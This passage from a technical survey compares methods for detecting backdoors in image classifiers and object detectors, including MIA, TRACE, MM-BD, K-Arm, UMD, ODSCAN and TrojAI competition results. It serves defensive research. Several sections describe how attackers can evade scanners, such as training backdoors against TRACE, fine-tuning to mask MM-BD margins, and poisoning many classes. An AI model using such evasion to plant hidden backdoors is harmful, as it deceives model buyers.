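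DistScan also needs the class counts of the training data. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because TrojAI supplies such statistics and many developers describe the composition of their training data without releasing it. But a buyer would often get the counts from the model's supplier, and a supplier who planted a backdoor could publish false counts that match the model's predictions.

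### MIA: disagreement between the two stages

Comparing the two stages of a two-stage detector is a way to check for backdoors without any information from the supplier. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network and the classification head should usually agree on whether a region contains an object. If the region proposal network assigns a very high probability to a region containing an object, but the classification head labels it "background" with high confidence, one of them may have a backdoor.

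Zhang, Liang and Li (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, turned this idea into a scanner called MIA. It scores each proposed region by how much the two stages disagree. Some disagreement is normal, because the stages do different jobs and some proposals are poor, so MIA ignores scores below a small threshold. It averages the rest and treats a high average as a sign of a backdoor. The defender can repair the model by reinitialising the infected stage and fine-tuning the whole detector on a small clean dataset.

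MIA cannot scan one-stage detectors such as YOLO. It also assumes that the backdoor is mainly in one stage of a two-stage detector. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption is why MIA struggles with scene-level attacks, which corrupt both the placement and the labelling of boxes and so leave less disagreement between the stages to measure.

### TRACE: testing an image at run time

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents TRACE, which checks individual images for triggers while a detector is in use. Unlike a scanner, TRACE can look for the trigger's effects directly, because the trigger is in the image during an attack. It requires only the detector's final boxes and confidence scores, plus some publicly available pictures.

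TRACE's first test changes the background by faintly blending 30 other scenes into the image, one at a time, and measures how much the detector's confidence in each detected object varies. Confidence in an ordinary object depends partly on its surroundings. In one example, the detector recognised a banana largely by the green plants around it. A trigger that the detector mistakes for a person keeps almost the same confidence in any scene. Some real objects, such as stop signs, are just as stable because they always look alike. TRACE therefore compares each stable object with a reference picture of its reported class and ignores it if the two are similar enough.

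A disappearance backdoor leaves no box to measure, so the second test adds an object. TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the image, which is useful precisely because detectors recognise stop signs almost anywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, confidence in the sign drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger, the confidence recovers, and objects that the trigger had hidden may reappear. TRACE combines the two tests into one score:

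$$\text{score}(x)=\sigma(V_{\text{sign}})-\sigma(V_{\text{background}}),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

$V_{\text{sign}}$ measures how much the results vary as the sign moves, and $V_{\text{background}}$ is the variance of the most stable object left after comparison with reference pictures. A high score suggests a trigger.

Across seven attacks on COCO, the average ROC-AUC was 0.90 for YOLOv5, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. Detector Cleanse, the earlier run-time defence from *BadDet*, scored between 0.63 and 0.66. These figures measure how well each method separates triggered images from clean ones, so they cannot be compared with the scores of scanners, which separate backdoored models from clean ones.

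Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade TRACE. The strongest penalty lowered TRACE's ROC-AUC to about 0.6, but the attacks then worked only 58–73% of the time, compared with 89–98% with the weakest penalty.

Xu and colleagues point out that a user has to scan a model only once, whereas a run-time test adds work for every input. With the recommended settings, TRACE runs the detector roughly 80 extra times per image. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, that adds 0.8 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. At 30 frames per second, a test that wrongly flags 1% of clean images also raises 18 false alarms a minute. TRACE cannot detect a backdoor until the attacker uses the trigger, so a month without an alarm does not show that the model is clean.

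Zeng and colleagues also object that a system which discards suspicious images is left without a view of its surroundings. Their ODPure cleans the images instead. It uses their finding that triggers are less predictable than ordinary objects when an image deteriorates. For example, defocus blur sharply reduced one trigger's success rate, while a change of contrast hardly affected it. TRACE, however, depends on triggers being more stable than ordinary objects. Both can be true, because a faint new background changes an object's surroundings but leaves the trigger's pattern mostly intact, while blur damages the pattern.

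## When several classes are poisoned

A backdoor that affects many classes changes more of a model's behaviour than one that affects a single class, but whether this makes it easier to find depends on how the scanner decides that a model is poisoned. Some scanners compare a model's classes with each other and look for one that stands out. They can miss the backdoor when several classes are poisoned, because each looks less unusual beside the others. Other scanners flag a model as soon as they find one working trigger, so each additional trigger gives them another chance to detect the backdoor.

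For scanners that take one measurement per possible target, the number of targets matters more than the number of poisoned classes. An all-to-one backdoor in a ten-class model poisons all ten classes but has only one target, which is the case the usual outlier tests were designed for.

### How poisoned classes hide one another

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its smallest working patch is more than two units below the median size. A unit is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. Suppose a clean model has ten classes with patch sizes of 95, 96, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 104 and 105 pixels. An attacker then turns some of the classes into targets, starting with those whose patch sizes are closest to 100, and their patches shrink to about 20 pixels.

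| Number of targets | Patch sizes of the targets | Median of all ten classes | Median distance | Highest index of any target | Flagged (index above 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 99.5 | 3 | 17.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 19, 20, 21 | 97 | 6 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 19 to 22 | 95.5 | 9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 18 to 22 | 58.5 | 39 | 0.7 | No |
| 6 | 18 to 23 | 22.5 | 4 | 0.8 | No |

With up to four targets, the clean classes still determine the median patch size, although the index falls as the spread grows. With five, the median falls between the two groups, and every class is about equally far from it. With six, the poisoned classes determine the median. The four clean classes are then the outliers, with indices of 12 to 14, but Neural Cleanse ignores unusually large patches. A test that also counted large patches would flag this model, but for its clean classes, and it would find nothing if all ten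 classes were targets.

The example assumes that each target has a small patch that works on every other class. Many backdoors with several targets have no such patch. If one trigger turns cats into dogs and horses into deer, a patch that turns every class into "dog" may have to be almost as large as in a clean model. The scanner then fails even with only two targets, because none of the patch sizes it measures is an outlier.

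Searching pair by pair avoids both problems. A ten-class model has 90 ordered pairs of source and target, and a single trigger can poison at most ten of them, because each source can have only one target. Poisoned pairs therefore make up at most 11% of all pairs, or 1.3% in a model with 80 classes, so they cannot determine the median. However, this method requires many more searches, and each one can produce a false alarm.

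Trojan Signatures, the outlier test on the last layer's weights, can fail with just two targets, because its score depends on the gap between the two largest row averages. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.020 gave a score of 0.56, above the threshold of 0.468. If a second target narrows the gap to 0.002, the score drops to about 0.06. The gradient argument of Fields and colleagues does not cover all-to-all backdoors. In these, each row gains positive multiples of features from its own class and one other, so no row would be expected to stand out.

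### MM-BD: how far one class can win

The same weakness affects a scanner that makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, measured how far each class's score can exceed all the others on any possible image:

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the score of class c before the model converts scores into probabilities. The search needs no clean photographs. It starts from 30 images of random noise, changes their pixels to increase the margin, and keeps the best result.

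A backdoor target tends to have an unusually large margin because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned training image, whereas real birds or lorries vary. Training therefore overfits to the trigger. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, in which the score of class c is $\mathbf{w}_c\cdot x$. Suppose the correct label wins by at least τ on every training image. Take a clean image x of class s, and a poisoned copy with the trigger v added and the label t:

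$$(\mathbf{w}_s-\mathbf{w}_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)\cdot (x+v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two lines gives $(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger alone therefore raises the target's score relative to the source's by at least twice the margin that training required for ordinary images. This bound is for a linear model, so it only suggests what to look for in a deep network.

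For the verdict, MM-BD sets aside the largest of the K margins and fits a distribution H, usually a gamma distribution, to the other K − 1. It then computes

$$p = 1 - H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

and flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin at the 99.9th percentile of H gives p = 0.009, and one at the 99th gives p = 0.086, so only the more extreme margin raises the alarm. MM-BD allows any number of source classes but assumes a single target. A second target would remain among the margins that define normal behaviour and widen the fitted distribution.

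MM-BD performed well when there was one target class. Wang and colleagues tested five trigger patterns on CIFAR-10, each with either one source class or all possible source classes, and trained 30 models for each combination. MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the right target in 77–100% of the models for each combination, and flagged 13% of 30 clean models. It took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

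Wang and colleagues call detecting all-to-all backdoors ill-posed, since no clean class is left to show what is normal. They trained ten models with such backdoors, giving every pair of classes its own random patch, and compared their margins with those of ten clean models. The margins separated the two groups almost completely, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, counting only false-alarm rates up to 25%. Comparing classes within a single model failed, so using the margins to detect these backdoors requires a threshold from clean models, which MM-BD was designed to do without.

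An attacker can create a similar masking effect without adding targets. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model to reduce the target class's margin and increase those of the other classes. MM-BD then gave p = 0.34 and missed the backdoor, which still worked on 96% of triggered images. The attack requires control of training and a lot of computation. One pass through the data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training.

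### Accepting any one working trigger

Masking does not occur if a scanner judges every recovered trigger against a fixed standard. Suppose a scanner recovers any given trigger with probability d, and the n triggers in a model are independent. It finds at least one with probability

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

With d = 0.6, the chance of detection is 60% for one trigger, 84% for two and 97% for four. The real gain is probably smaller, because a search that misses one trigger in a model is likely to miss the others too.

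The extra chances also help only if the scanner searches the right pairs. In an 80-class model with 6,320 pairs, a scanner that tries five pairs at random has a 0.08% chance of including the poisoned pair if there is only one. Even if a single trigger poisons 80 pairs, the maximum possible, the chance of including a poisoned pair is about 6%. ODSCAN, the trigger-inversion scanner for object detectors, therefore still needs its shortlist of suspicious pairs when many classes are poisoned.

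K-Arm selects more gradually. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, borrowed the idea from the problem of a gambler who must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each "arm" is one hypothesis about the backdoor. A classifier with N classes has N arms for triggers that work on every class and N(N − 1) for triggers that work on particular pairs, giving N² in total, or 6,400 for 80 classes.

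The scan has four stages.

1. **Screen the arms.** Run the model on clean images. Keep a pair only if the target's score is in the top quarter of all classes for at least 90% of the source's images. For triggers that work on every class, the requirement is 65% of all images.
2. **Warm up.** Give every remaining arm two rounds of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger than before that still works on 99% of the images, or when it runs out of time.
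3. **Choose what to continue.** At each step, continue with the arm that has the highest priority 70% of the time, and with a random arm otherwise. A pair discarded too early can therefore return.
4. **Decide.** Flag the model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, which was 300 for the TrojAI models.

An arm's priority combines how quickly its trigger has been shrinking with how small it is now:

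$$A = \frac{S_{\text{first}}-S_{\text{now}}}{t} + \frac{10^5}{S_{\text{now}}}$$

S is the trigger's size and t is the time spent on the arm. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts its explanation.) A trigger that shrinks from 5,000 to 2,500 in 20 seconds gets 125 + 40 = 165. One that shrinks from 2,000 to 400 in 100 seconds gets 16 + 250 = 266. How fast the trigger shrinks matters most early in the scan, and its size matters more later.

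In samples of 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds, the true target had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of cases after the warm-up and in about 90% after further optimisation.

For class pairs, K-Arm also divides the priority by the priority of the reverse direction. If two classes naturally resemble each other, a small patch can usually turn either into the other, whereas a planted trigger normally makes only one direction easy. On models from rounds 2 to 4 that were either clean or had polygon triggers, this check raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%. However, it assumes that a backdoor works in only one direction, so it could mistake a backdoor that swaps two classes for a natural resemblance.

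K-Arm's final rule flags a model if it finds one sufficiently small trigger, so it does not assume that the other classes are clean. This requires a fixed threshold for trigger size. Shen and colleagues explored the settings on 40 models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored, and a threshold of 300 may not suit a different kind of image.

ODSCAN uses a similar rule and flags a model if it recovers one trigger that works often enough and with enough confidence. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on multi-effect backdoors, which combine several kinds of misbehaviour in a detector. ODSCAN detected all ten models of each type. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%, so the result shows that combined effects do not defeat the scanner, but the sample is too small to show whether they make detection easier.

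### UMD: triggers that carry over between pairs

Xiang and colleagues designed UMD for arbitrary class mappings. They assume that all poisoned pairs share one trigger, but they make no assumption about how many pairs or targets there are. A patch recovered for one poisoned pair should therefore work on the others. If the attacker poisoned both "cat to dog" and "horse to deer", a patch recovered for the first should also make the classifier label horses as deer, whereas a patch that works because cats resemble dogs should have no such effect.

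UMD first recovers a trigger for every ordered pair of classes. For any two pairs a and b, it then measures the transferability $T_{ab}$, which is the share of clean images from b's source class that the model assigns to b's target class after UMD adds the trigger recovered for a. A ten-class model has 90 pairs and therefore 8,010 transferability values. Xiang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect attack and perfect recovery, transferability from one poisoned pair to another is at least as high as from a poisoned pair to a clean one.

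The next step is to find a set of pairs whose triggers work on each other but not on the rest. UMD scores a candidate set 𝒜 by

$$H(\mathcal A)=\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\frac{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A\setminus a}(T_{aa'}+T_{a'a})}{2(|\mathcal A|-1)}\;-\;\max_{b\notin\mathcal A}\frac{\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}T_{ab}}{|\mathcal A|}$$

The first term is the average transferability of the set's weakest member, and the second is the average transfer to the strongest pair outside the set. Suppose a model has three poisoned pairs, transferability among them is 0.9, and every other value is 0.1. A set with only two of the poisoned pairs scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the third is outside the set. A set with all three scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Adding a clean pair lowers the score to 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The score therefore peaks at the right number of pairs, so the defender does not need to know that number in advance.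 UMD builds the set one pair at a time and repeats the process from five starting points.

This procedure returns a set even for a clean model, so UMD still has to test whether the set's triggers are unusually small. With $z_a$ as the size of the trigger for pair a, the test statistic is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{med}_{a\in\mathcal A}\,z_a^{-1}-\operatorname{med}_{b\notin\mathcal A}\,z_b^{-1}}{1.4826\,\sigma}$$

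where σ is the median distance from the median among the pairs outside the set. The suspected pairs have no influence on what counts as normal. The same change would rescue the ten-class example with six targets. Without those six, the remaining sizes are 95, 96, 104 and 105, with a median of 100 and a median distance of 4.5. The typical poisoned size of 20.5 then has an index of about 12, where the original test gave 0.8. (UMD uses reciprocals of the sizes, but the principle is the same.)

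The threshold rises with the number of pairs. It is about 3.2 for 85 pairs outside the set and about 4.0 for 1,760, as in a model with 43 traffic-sign classes. A fixed threshold of 2 would be far too low. If 85 clean values followed a normal distribution, the chance that at least one exceeded 2 would be 86%.

Xiang and colleagues tested how much the transferability step contributes, using CIFAR-10 models with a faint X-shaped trigger and ten clean models. A version that only searched all the pairs for small triggers detected every backdoor, but it also flagged all ten clean models, even at a nominal confidence of 99.9%. Using transferability as a simple second check left six false alarms at the usual 95% confidence. The full method raised one false alarm, and it missed one backdoored model in ten in two of the four settings. Pair-by-pair searching therefore solves the masking problem only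 if the scanner can also discard naturally vulnerable pairs.

UMD identifies the poisoned class pairs, which helps with repair. On CIFAR-10, it found 88–100% of them on average in the models it flagged. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the recovered triggers reduced average attack success to 11.2% or less. On Imagenette, which has larger photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, UMD found only 65% of the pairs in all-to-all backdoors. Xiang and colleagues suspect that naturally vulnerable pairs interfered with its selection of pairs.

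UMD detected eight out of ten one-to-one backdoors, even though it looks for groups of poisoned pairs and these backdoors have only one. It succeeded because the trigger usually worked on other source classes too. In some of these models, more than 80% of the triggered images from a class the attacker had not chosen were misclassified as the target. TrojAI's test team trained its one-to-one backdoors not to affect other source classes, so UMD might do worse on them.

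To handle several triggers, Xiang and colleagues extended UMD to select five groups in succession and test each separately. They tried it on ten models, each with three all-to-one backdoors that had their own patches and targets. UMD found 28 of the 30 triggers, falsely detected two groups, and flagged every model. The defender has to choose how many groups to look for, but this number can be higher than the number of triggers.

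UMD is slow because it runs a search for every class pair. A scan took about 0.3 hours on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on GTSRB and 4.3 hours on Imagenette. At the Imagenette rate of about 172 seconds per pair, scanning the 6,320 pairs of an 80-class model would take more than 12 days. Xiang and colleagues tested UMD only on classifiers. On a detector, the method would also have to handle the positions of the trigger and the affected boxes.

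### Detection rates as the number of pairs grows

Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with five other scanners on 280 backdoored classifiers. Half of the settings used the faint X, and half used a small patch with random colours in a random place. The other scanners were Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD, K-Arm and PT-RED. PT-RED searches for faint perturbations one class pair at a time, but assumes a single target when deciding whether a model is backdoored. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models flagged, out of 20 backdoored models per setting and ten clean ones.

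| Scanner | Clean models | All-to-one | Two pairs | Five pairs | Eight pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 40% | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| ABS | set to 5% | 90% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| PT-RED | 30% | 55% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| MNTD | set to 5% | 45% | 65% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| K-Arm | set to 5% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| UMD | 10% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

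Xiang and colleagues chose the thresholds for ABS, MNTD and K-Arm so that each would flag 5% of the clean models across all the datasets. They did not tune UMD this way, which makes its lead more impressive. However, each setting had 20 models, so one model changes a result by five percentage points.

Neural Cleanse flagged a smaller share of the models with several targets than of the clean ones, so its alarms are not evidence of these backdoors. Detection collapsed even with only two poisoned pairs, when at least eight of the ten classes were not targets. The clean classes still determined the median, so masking cannot be the main cause. A more likely explanation is that Neural Cleanse searches for one patch that works on all source classes.

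K-Arm was the best of the older scanners, probably because it can search individual pairs. But its detection rate fell from 100% to 45% as the number of pairs grew, even though each additional pair should have given it another chance to find a backdoor. On GTSRB the rate fell from 100% to 75%, and on Imagenette it showed no steady trend.

One possible explanation is that all-to-all attacks are weaker. On CIFAR-10, the patch worked on 99.7% of images in all-to-one backdoors but on 91.4% in all-to-all ones, and the faint X worked on 97.9% and 87.3%. To send each class to its own target, the model still has to recognise what the picture shows, so attack success rarely exceeds ordinary accuracy. K-Arm as published accepts a trigger only if it works on 99% of the images, a test that the attacker's own trigger would fail in many of these models. UMD requires 90%, and Xiang and colleagues warn against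 setting the threshold higher than the model's accuracy. A rule that accepts any one trigger therefore benefits from more poisoned classes only if it also tolerates weaker triggers.

Weaker triggers also disadvantage the attacker. On Imagenette, most attempts to plant a patch backdoor with eight pairs or an all-to-all mapping failed, and Xiang and colleagues left those settings out of the comparison.

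### Several triggers in the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI's image classifiers included models with more than one trigger. Reese and colleagues fitted decision trees to imitate each successful detector, then measured how much each property of a model shifted the detector's accuracy.

Round 4 had 288 models with up to two triggers each. Having a single trigger shifted Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. The method measures the size of a shift but not its direction, though Reese and colleagues interpret the result to mean that single-trigger models were harder to detect. They also suggest that triggers were harder to find when they were present in a large share of the training data, but in their summary of the same round they describe low shares as the difficult case.

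The team's detectors were probably versions of K-Arm. Shen and colleagues come from Purdue and Rutgers, and their round 4 results for K-Arm, a cross-entropy of 0.33 and a ROC-AUC of 0.90, match the team's averages. If the detectors were versions of K-Arm, the direction of the effect makes sense, because a second trigger gives K-Arm another chance to find one that is small enough. Extra triggers in TrojAI also differ from the extra pairs in Xiang and colleagues' tests, where one trigger had to produce all the wrong answers and became less reliable.

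In round 11, which had 216 models with up to four triggers each, accuracy varied by no more than two points with the number of triggers. This result covers 96 detectors from six teams, so it is better evidence about scanners in general than the figure for one team in round 4. But it doesn't cover models with more poisoned classes than clean ones, because four triggers can add at most four targets, about a quarter of the classes in a model with 15.

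The number of classes mattered more. Detection accuracy in round 11 was 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for those with more. A larger share of poisoned classes may have contributed to the lower accuracy, but models with few classes also give scanners fewer clean classes for comparison. The analysis cannot separate such causes well because it covered too few models. In round 4, for example, it used about 300, while the properties studied allowed about 900 million combinations.

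Scanners that learn from reference models also avoid the outlier problem. A classifier trained on weights compares the suspect model with other models, so it doesn't need a majority of clean classes or a single target, but it does need reference models with similar backdoors. Linear weight classification did very well in round 11, where models could have up to four triggers, but its reference models came from the same round. Several triggers are therefore no obstacle when the reference models include them. The round 11 results don't include the stricter test of training the classifier only on backdoors with one target and then trying it on models with several.

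The closest test is of MNTD, the behavioural meta-classifier, and the results conflict. In Xu and colleagues' tests, MNTD ranked all-to-all CIFAR-10 models almost perfectly using only all-to-one reference backdoors. Xiang and colleagues also used all-to-one references, but MNTD detected none of their all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. The two measures differ, and a scanner can rank models fairly well but score few of them above a strict threshold. But in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, MNTD also detected only 45% of the all-to-one backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 25% on GTSRB. They attribute this to architectural differences between the reference models and the models under test, so the zero detection rates may reflect architecture as much as the number of targets.

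The obvious remedy is to add models with several targets to the reference set. These models can cover only a small sample of the possible mappings, so the scanner has to learn something the mappings have in common.

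## Whether detection survives new architectures and datasets

A buyer who scans a model may know little about how the supplier made it. The model may have an architecture that the scanner's developers never tried, and its training images may show very different things from the images they used. Trigger inversion should have an advantage here because it mostly compares the suspect model's output with and without a patch. Most weight-based methods compare the model with reference models, and the comparison may be meaningless if the reference models are too different from it.

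Researchers can give developers labelled examples of the new models and test whether the same approach still works after retraining, or they can run a finished scanner unchanged on models from elsewhere. Running it unchanged is closer to the buyer's situation, but most of the evidence on object detectors comes from retrained scanners.

### Rounds 10 and 13 of TrojAI

NIST planned TrojAI's second object-detector contest, round 13 (2023), as a comparison with round 10 (2022). It wanted to learn how well scanners work on several kinds of image and how a model's spare capacity affects detection.

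| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO photographs | Synthetic road scenes with invented traffic signs; aerial photographs |
| Architectures | SSD, Faster R-CNN | SSD, Faster R-CNN, DETR |
| Effects of the backdoors | Misclassification, disappearance | The same two, plus false objects and moved boxes |
| Training models | 144 | 121 |
| Training models per architecture | 72 of each | 47 SSD, 43 Faster R-CNN, 31 DETR |
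| Test models | 144 | 185 or 192 |

In round 10, every model was trained on the same collection of photographs. In round 13, about three-quarters of the training models learned to find invented signs that NIST had pasted onto road scenes. According to Cheng and colleagues, each model learned only a few of the thousands of signs. Two models with the same architecture could therefore have quite different tasks. The other models were trained on DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs. NIST made no DETR models with DOTA because the training was unstable.

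Round 13's triggers could also be conditional. A red square might activate the backdoor when a red triangle would not, or a trigger might work only with the right colour, texture or position on the object.

The best-supported size for round 13's training set is 121 models, though sources disagree. The percentages in Cheng and colleagues' results fit only that number, with 64 clean models and 57 backdoored ones, although their paper states 185. Huster and colleagues also give 121. NIST's data record describes 128 models, half of them backdoored, so seven backdoored models seem to be missing from the set.

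### The scores side by side

The table shows the published results on TrojAI's test server. A dash means the sources give no score for that method in that round. Lower cross-entropy is better.

| Method | Round 10 ROC-AUC | Round 10 cross-entropy | Round 13 ROC-AUC | Round 13 cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weight classification, main version | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| The same, without subtracting the reference model | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
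| The same as the main version, with sorted weights | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Weight histograms (SRI) | 0.88 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Weight statistics (International Computer Science Institute) | – | – | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gradients analysed like weights (SRI) | – | – | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Table of relabelled objects (SRI) | – | – | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.212 | 0.926 | 0.283 |
| Customised ODSCAN | 0.963 | 0.168 | – | – |

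Linear weight classification tied for first place in round 10 but performed at about chance in round 13. Huster and colleagues tried seven versions, which scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in round 10 and between 0.51 and 0.56 in round 13. They trained a new classifier on each round's own reference models, so the drop did not come from applying an old scanner to new models. Leaving out the reference-model subtraction lowered the score by 0.06 in round 10 and made no useful difference in round 13.

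The score of ODSCAN, the trigger-inversion scanner, fell by 0.025. With roughly 90 clean and 90 backdoored test models, a score near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could easily produce a fall of this size. ODSCAN was the only entry to meet round 13's target, a cross-entropy below about 0.34.

The remaining methods' results did not divide simply by whether a method read weights or studied behaviour. Weight statistics reached 0.75 in round 13, far above guessing and level with SRI's behavioural table of relabelled objects. The scanner took 34 hours in that round, or about 11 minutes for each of the 185 test models, compared with about seven minutes per model for ODSCAN, though the two timings may come from different machines.

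The gradient method is partly behavioural and partly weight-based. It runs the model on images with trial triggers, computes how training on them would change each weight, and summarises those changes in histograms. On round 11's image classifiers, SRI got a ROC-AUC of 0.90 with this method, against 0.68 with histograms of the weights themselves. In round 13 it found nothing. Reese and colleagues suggest that the trial triggers may not have activated the backdoors, or that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent pattern in the gradients.

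### Two conflicts over the results

The ODSCAN paper, by Cheng and colleagues, gives the best weight-based score in round 13 as 0.694, while the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, gives 0.75. Both can be right, because the final report came out two years later and the test server went on accepting entries for the round. The 0.694 was probably the best score at the time of the ODSCAN paper.

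The disagreement about who won round 10 affects the argument more. Cheng and colleagues, who came second with ODSCAN, suspected that the winner had combined trigger inversion with a meta-classifier trained on reference models, which they thought would suit a round with two architectures and one dataset. The method's performance fell from 0.963 in round 10 to 0.763 in round 13, and they took this as evidence that ODSCAN generalises better.

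The final report contradicts the guess. In its section on object detection, Reese and colleagues describe the round 10 winner as a customised version of ODSCAN from the same research group, and their results table credits Purdue with the winning scores. NIST's pages describe the models but give no scores, so they cannot confirm either account. The final report's account is more credible because Reese and colleagues were in a position to know. They do not explain the customisation, which could have included a trained component.

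Cheng and colleagues were comparing two teams' scanners, not one method that fell from 0.963 to 0.763, since the round 13 score and its cross-entropy of 0.585 match those in SRI's table of relabelled objects. The collapse of linear weight classification does support their view of reference-based methods, but their paper does not mention it.

### ODSCAN against two trained behavioural scanners

Cheng and colleagues also compared ODSCAN with MNTD and ULP, the two scanners that learn their test images from reference models. They used the training models from both rounds.

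| Images | Architecture | Models | MNTD | ULP | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | SSD | 72 | 0.727 | 0.607 | 0.938 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 72 | 0.906 | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Aerial | SSD | 15 | 0.813 | 0.527 | 0.929 |
| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | 15 | 0.766 | 0.616 | 0.938 |
| Synthetic | SSD | 32 | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.844 |
| Synthetic | Faster R-CNN | 28 | 0.660 | 0.571 | 0.896 |
| Synthetic | DETR | 31 | 0.580 | 0.548 | 1.000 |
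| Average | | | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.935 |

All three scanners in the table are behavioural, including MNTD and ULP, which Cheng and colleagues classify as weight analysis. The comparison therefore doesn't show that trigger inversion beats weight analysis, and it doesn't measure how much information the weights contain.

The comparison is also a weak test of MNTD and ULP. Cheng and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which means they trained a scanner on four-fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, five times. If they did this separately for each row, as the table suggests, the scanners for aerial images had 12 reference models each, compared with the 4,096 that MNTD's developers normally used.

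ODSCAN's figures have biases in both directions. It gives a yes-or-no verdict, and for such a scanner the ROC-AUC reduces to

$$\text{ROC-AUC}=\frac{\text{detection rate}+(1-\text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

On the synthetic SSD models, ODSCAN found 14 of 16 backdoors and raised 3 false alarms on 16 clean models, for a balanced accuracy of (0.875 + 0.8125) / 2 = 0.844. A graded score might have ranked the models better than these yes-or-no verdicts. However, its developers had chosen its thresholds on these same models, which may have inflated the result.

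MNTD averaged 0.82 on COCO, 0.79 on aerial images and 0.63 on synthetic ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The COCO models all shared one training set and the aerial models shared another, while each synthetic model learned a different selection of signs. The number of reference models does not explain the pattern, because the aerial rows have the fewest and still score higher than the synthetic ones, although with only 15 models per row the aerial scores are very uncertain. ULP does not follow the same pattern, since its lowest score is on aerial images.

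Variety in what the models had learned seems to make detection harder, at least for MNTD, even when the scanner is trained and tested on the same mixture of models. ODSCAN did worst on synthetic SSD models but classified all 31 DETR models correctly.

### What made models harder to judge

Reese and colleagues' sensitivity study, the decision-tree analysis of successful scanners, also covered both object-detection rounds.

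| Round | Easier models | Accuracy | Harder models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fewer than 4 training epochs | 94% | 4 or more | 75% |
| 10 | No random colour distortion in training | 95% | Colour distortion | 79% |
| 10 | mAP on clean validation images of 0.30 or more | 87% | Below 0.30 | 79% |
| 13 | Fewer than 51 training epochs | 82% | 51 or more | 76% |
| 13 | Six or more classes | 83% | Fewer than six | 73% |
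| 13 | mAP on clean test images below 0.66 | 90% | 0.66 or more | 79% |
| 13 | mAP on poisoned test images below 0.74 | 91% | 0.74 or more | 72% |

In both rounds, scanners were less accurate on models trained for more epochs (passes through the training data). Scanners did better on models with higher mean average precision (mAP, the standard measure of an object detector's accuracy) in round 10, but on models with lower mAP in round 13. Reese and colleagues suggest that this reversal may arise because one round's figures come from validation images and the other's from test images.

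In round 10, detection depended heavily on what the backdoor did. On average, the successful scanners correctly judged 67% of the models with misclassification backdoors and 89% of all other models. We calculate from the counts in the study's table that the 89% combines about 93% for models with disappearance backdoors and 87% for clean models.

Some of these associations may not be causal. Training length partly depends on how quickly a model learns, which depends on the images, the settings and perhaps the backdoor. The study also has two apparent inconsistencies. It lists the number of epochs "for early stopping or training" among the settings that made no difference in round 10, although the number of epochs ranks first in its table. The listed setting may refer to limits that the test team set in advance. According to the text, bigger triggers were also easier to find, but the table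 shows 89% accuracy for triggers with a maximum size below 6% of the object and 78% for larger ones.

The study found that architecture shifted accuracy by no more than two percentage points in either round. This does not settle whether scanners survive new architectures, because the test team kept only scanners that had already done well. Each had to have a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and be able to process more than half of the models.

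In round 10, 70 scanners from ten teams qualified, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.91. The finding covers several kinds of method but only two architectures. In round 13, only ten scanners qualified, all from the team that included ODSCAN's developers. The test team then relaxed both limits to 0.7, which admitted two scanners from SRI and three from the International Computer Science Institute. Linear weight classification would still have failed to qualify. Because methods that failed on the new models were excluded from the result, the finding mostly describes the method that still worked.

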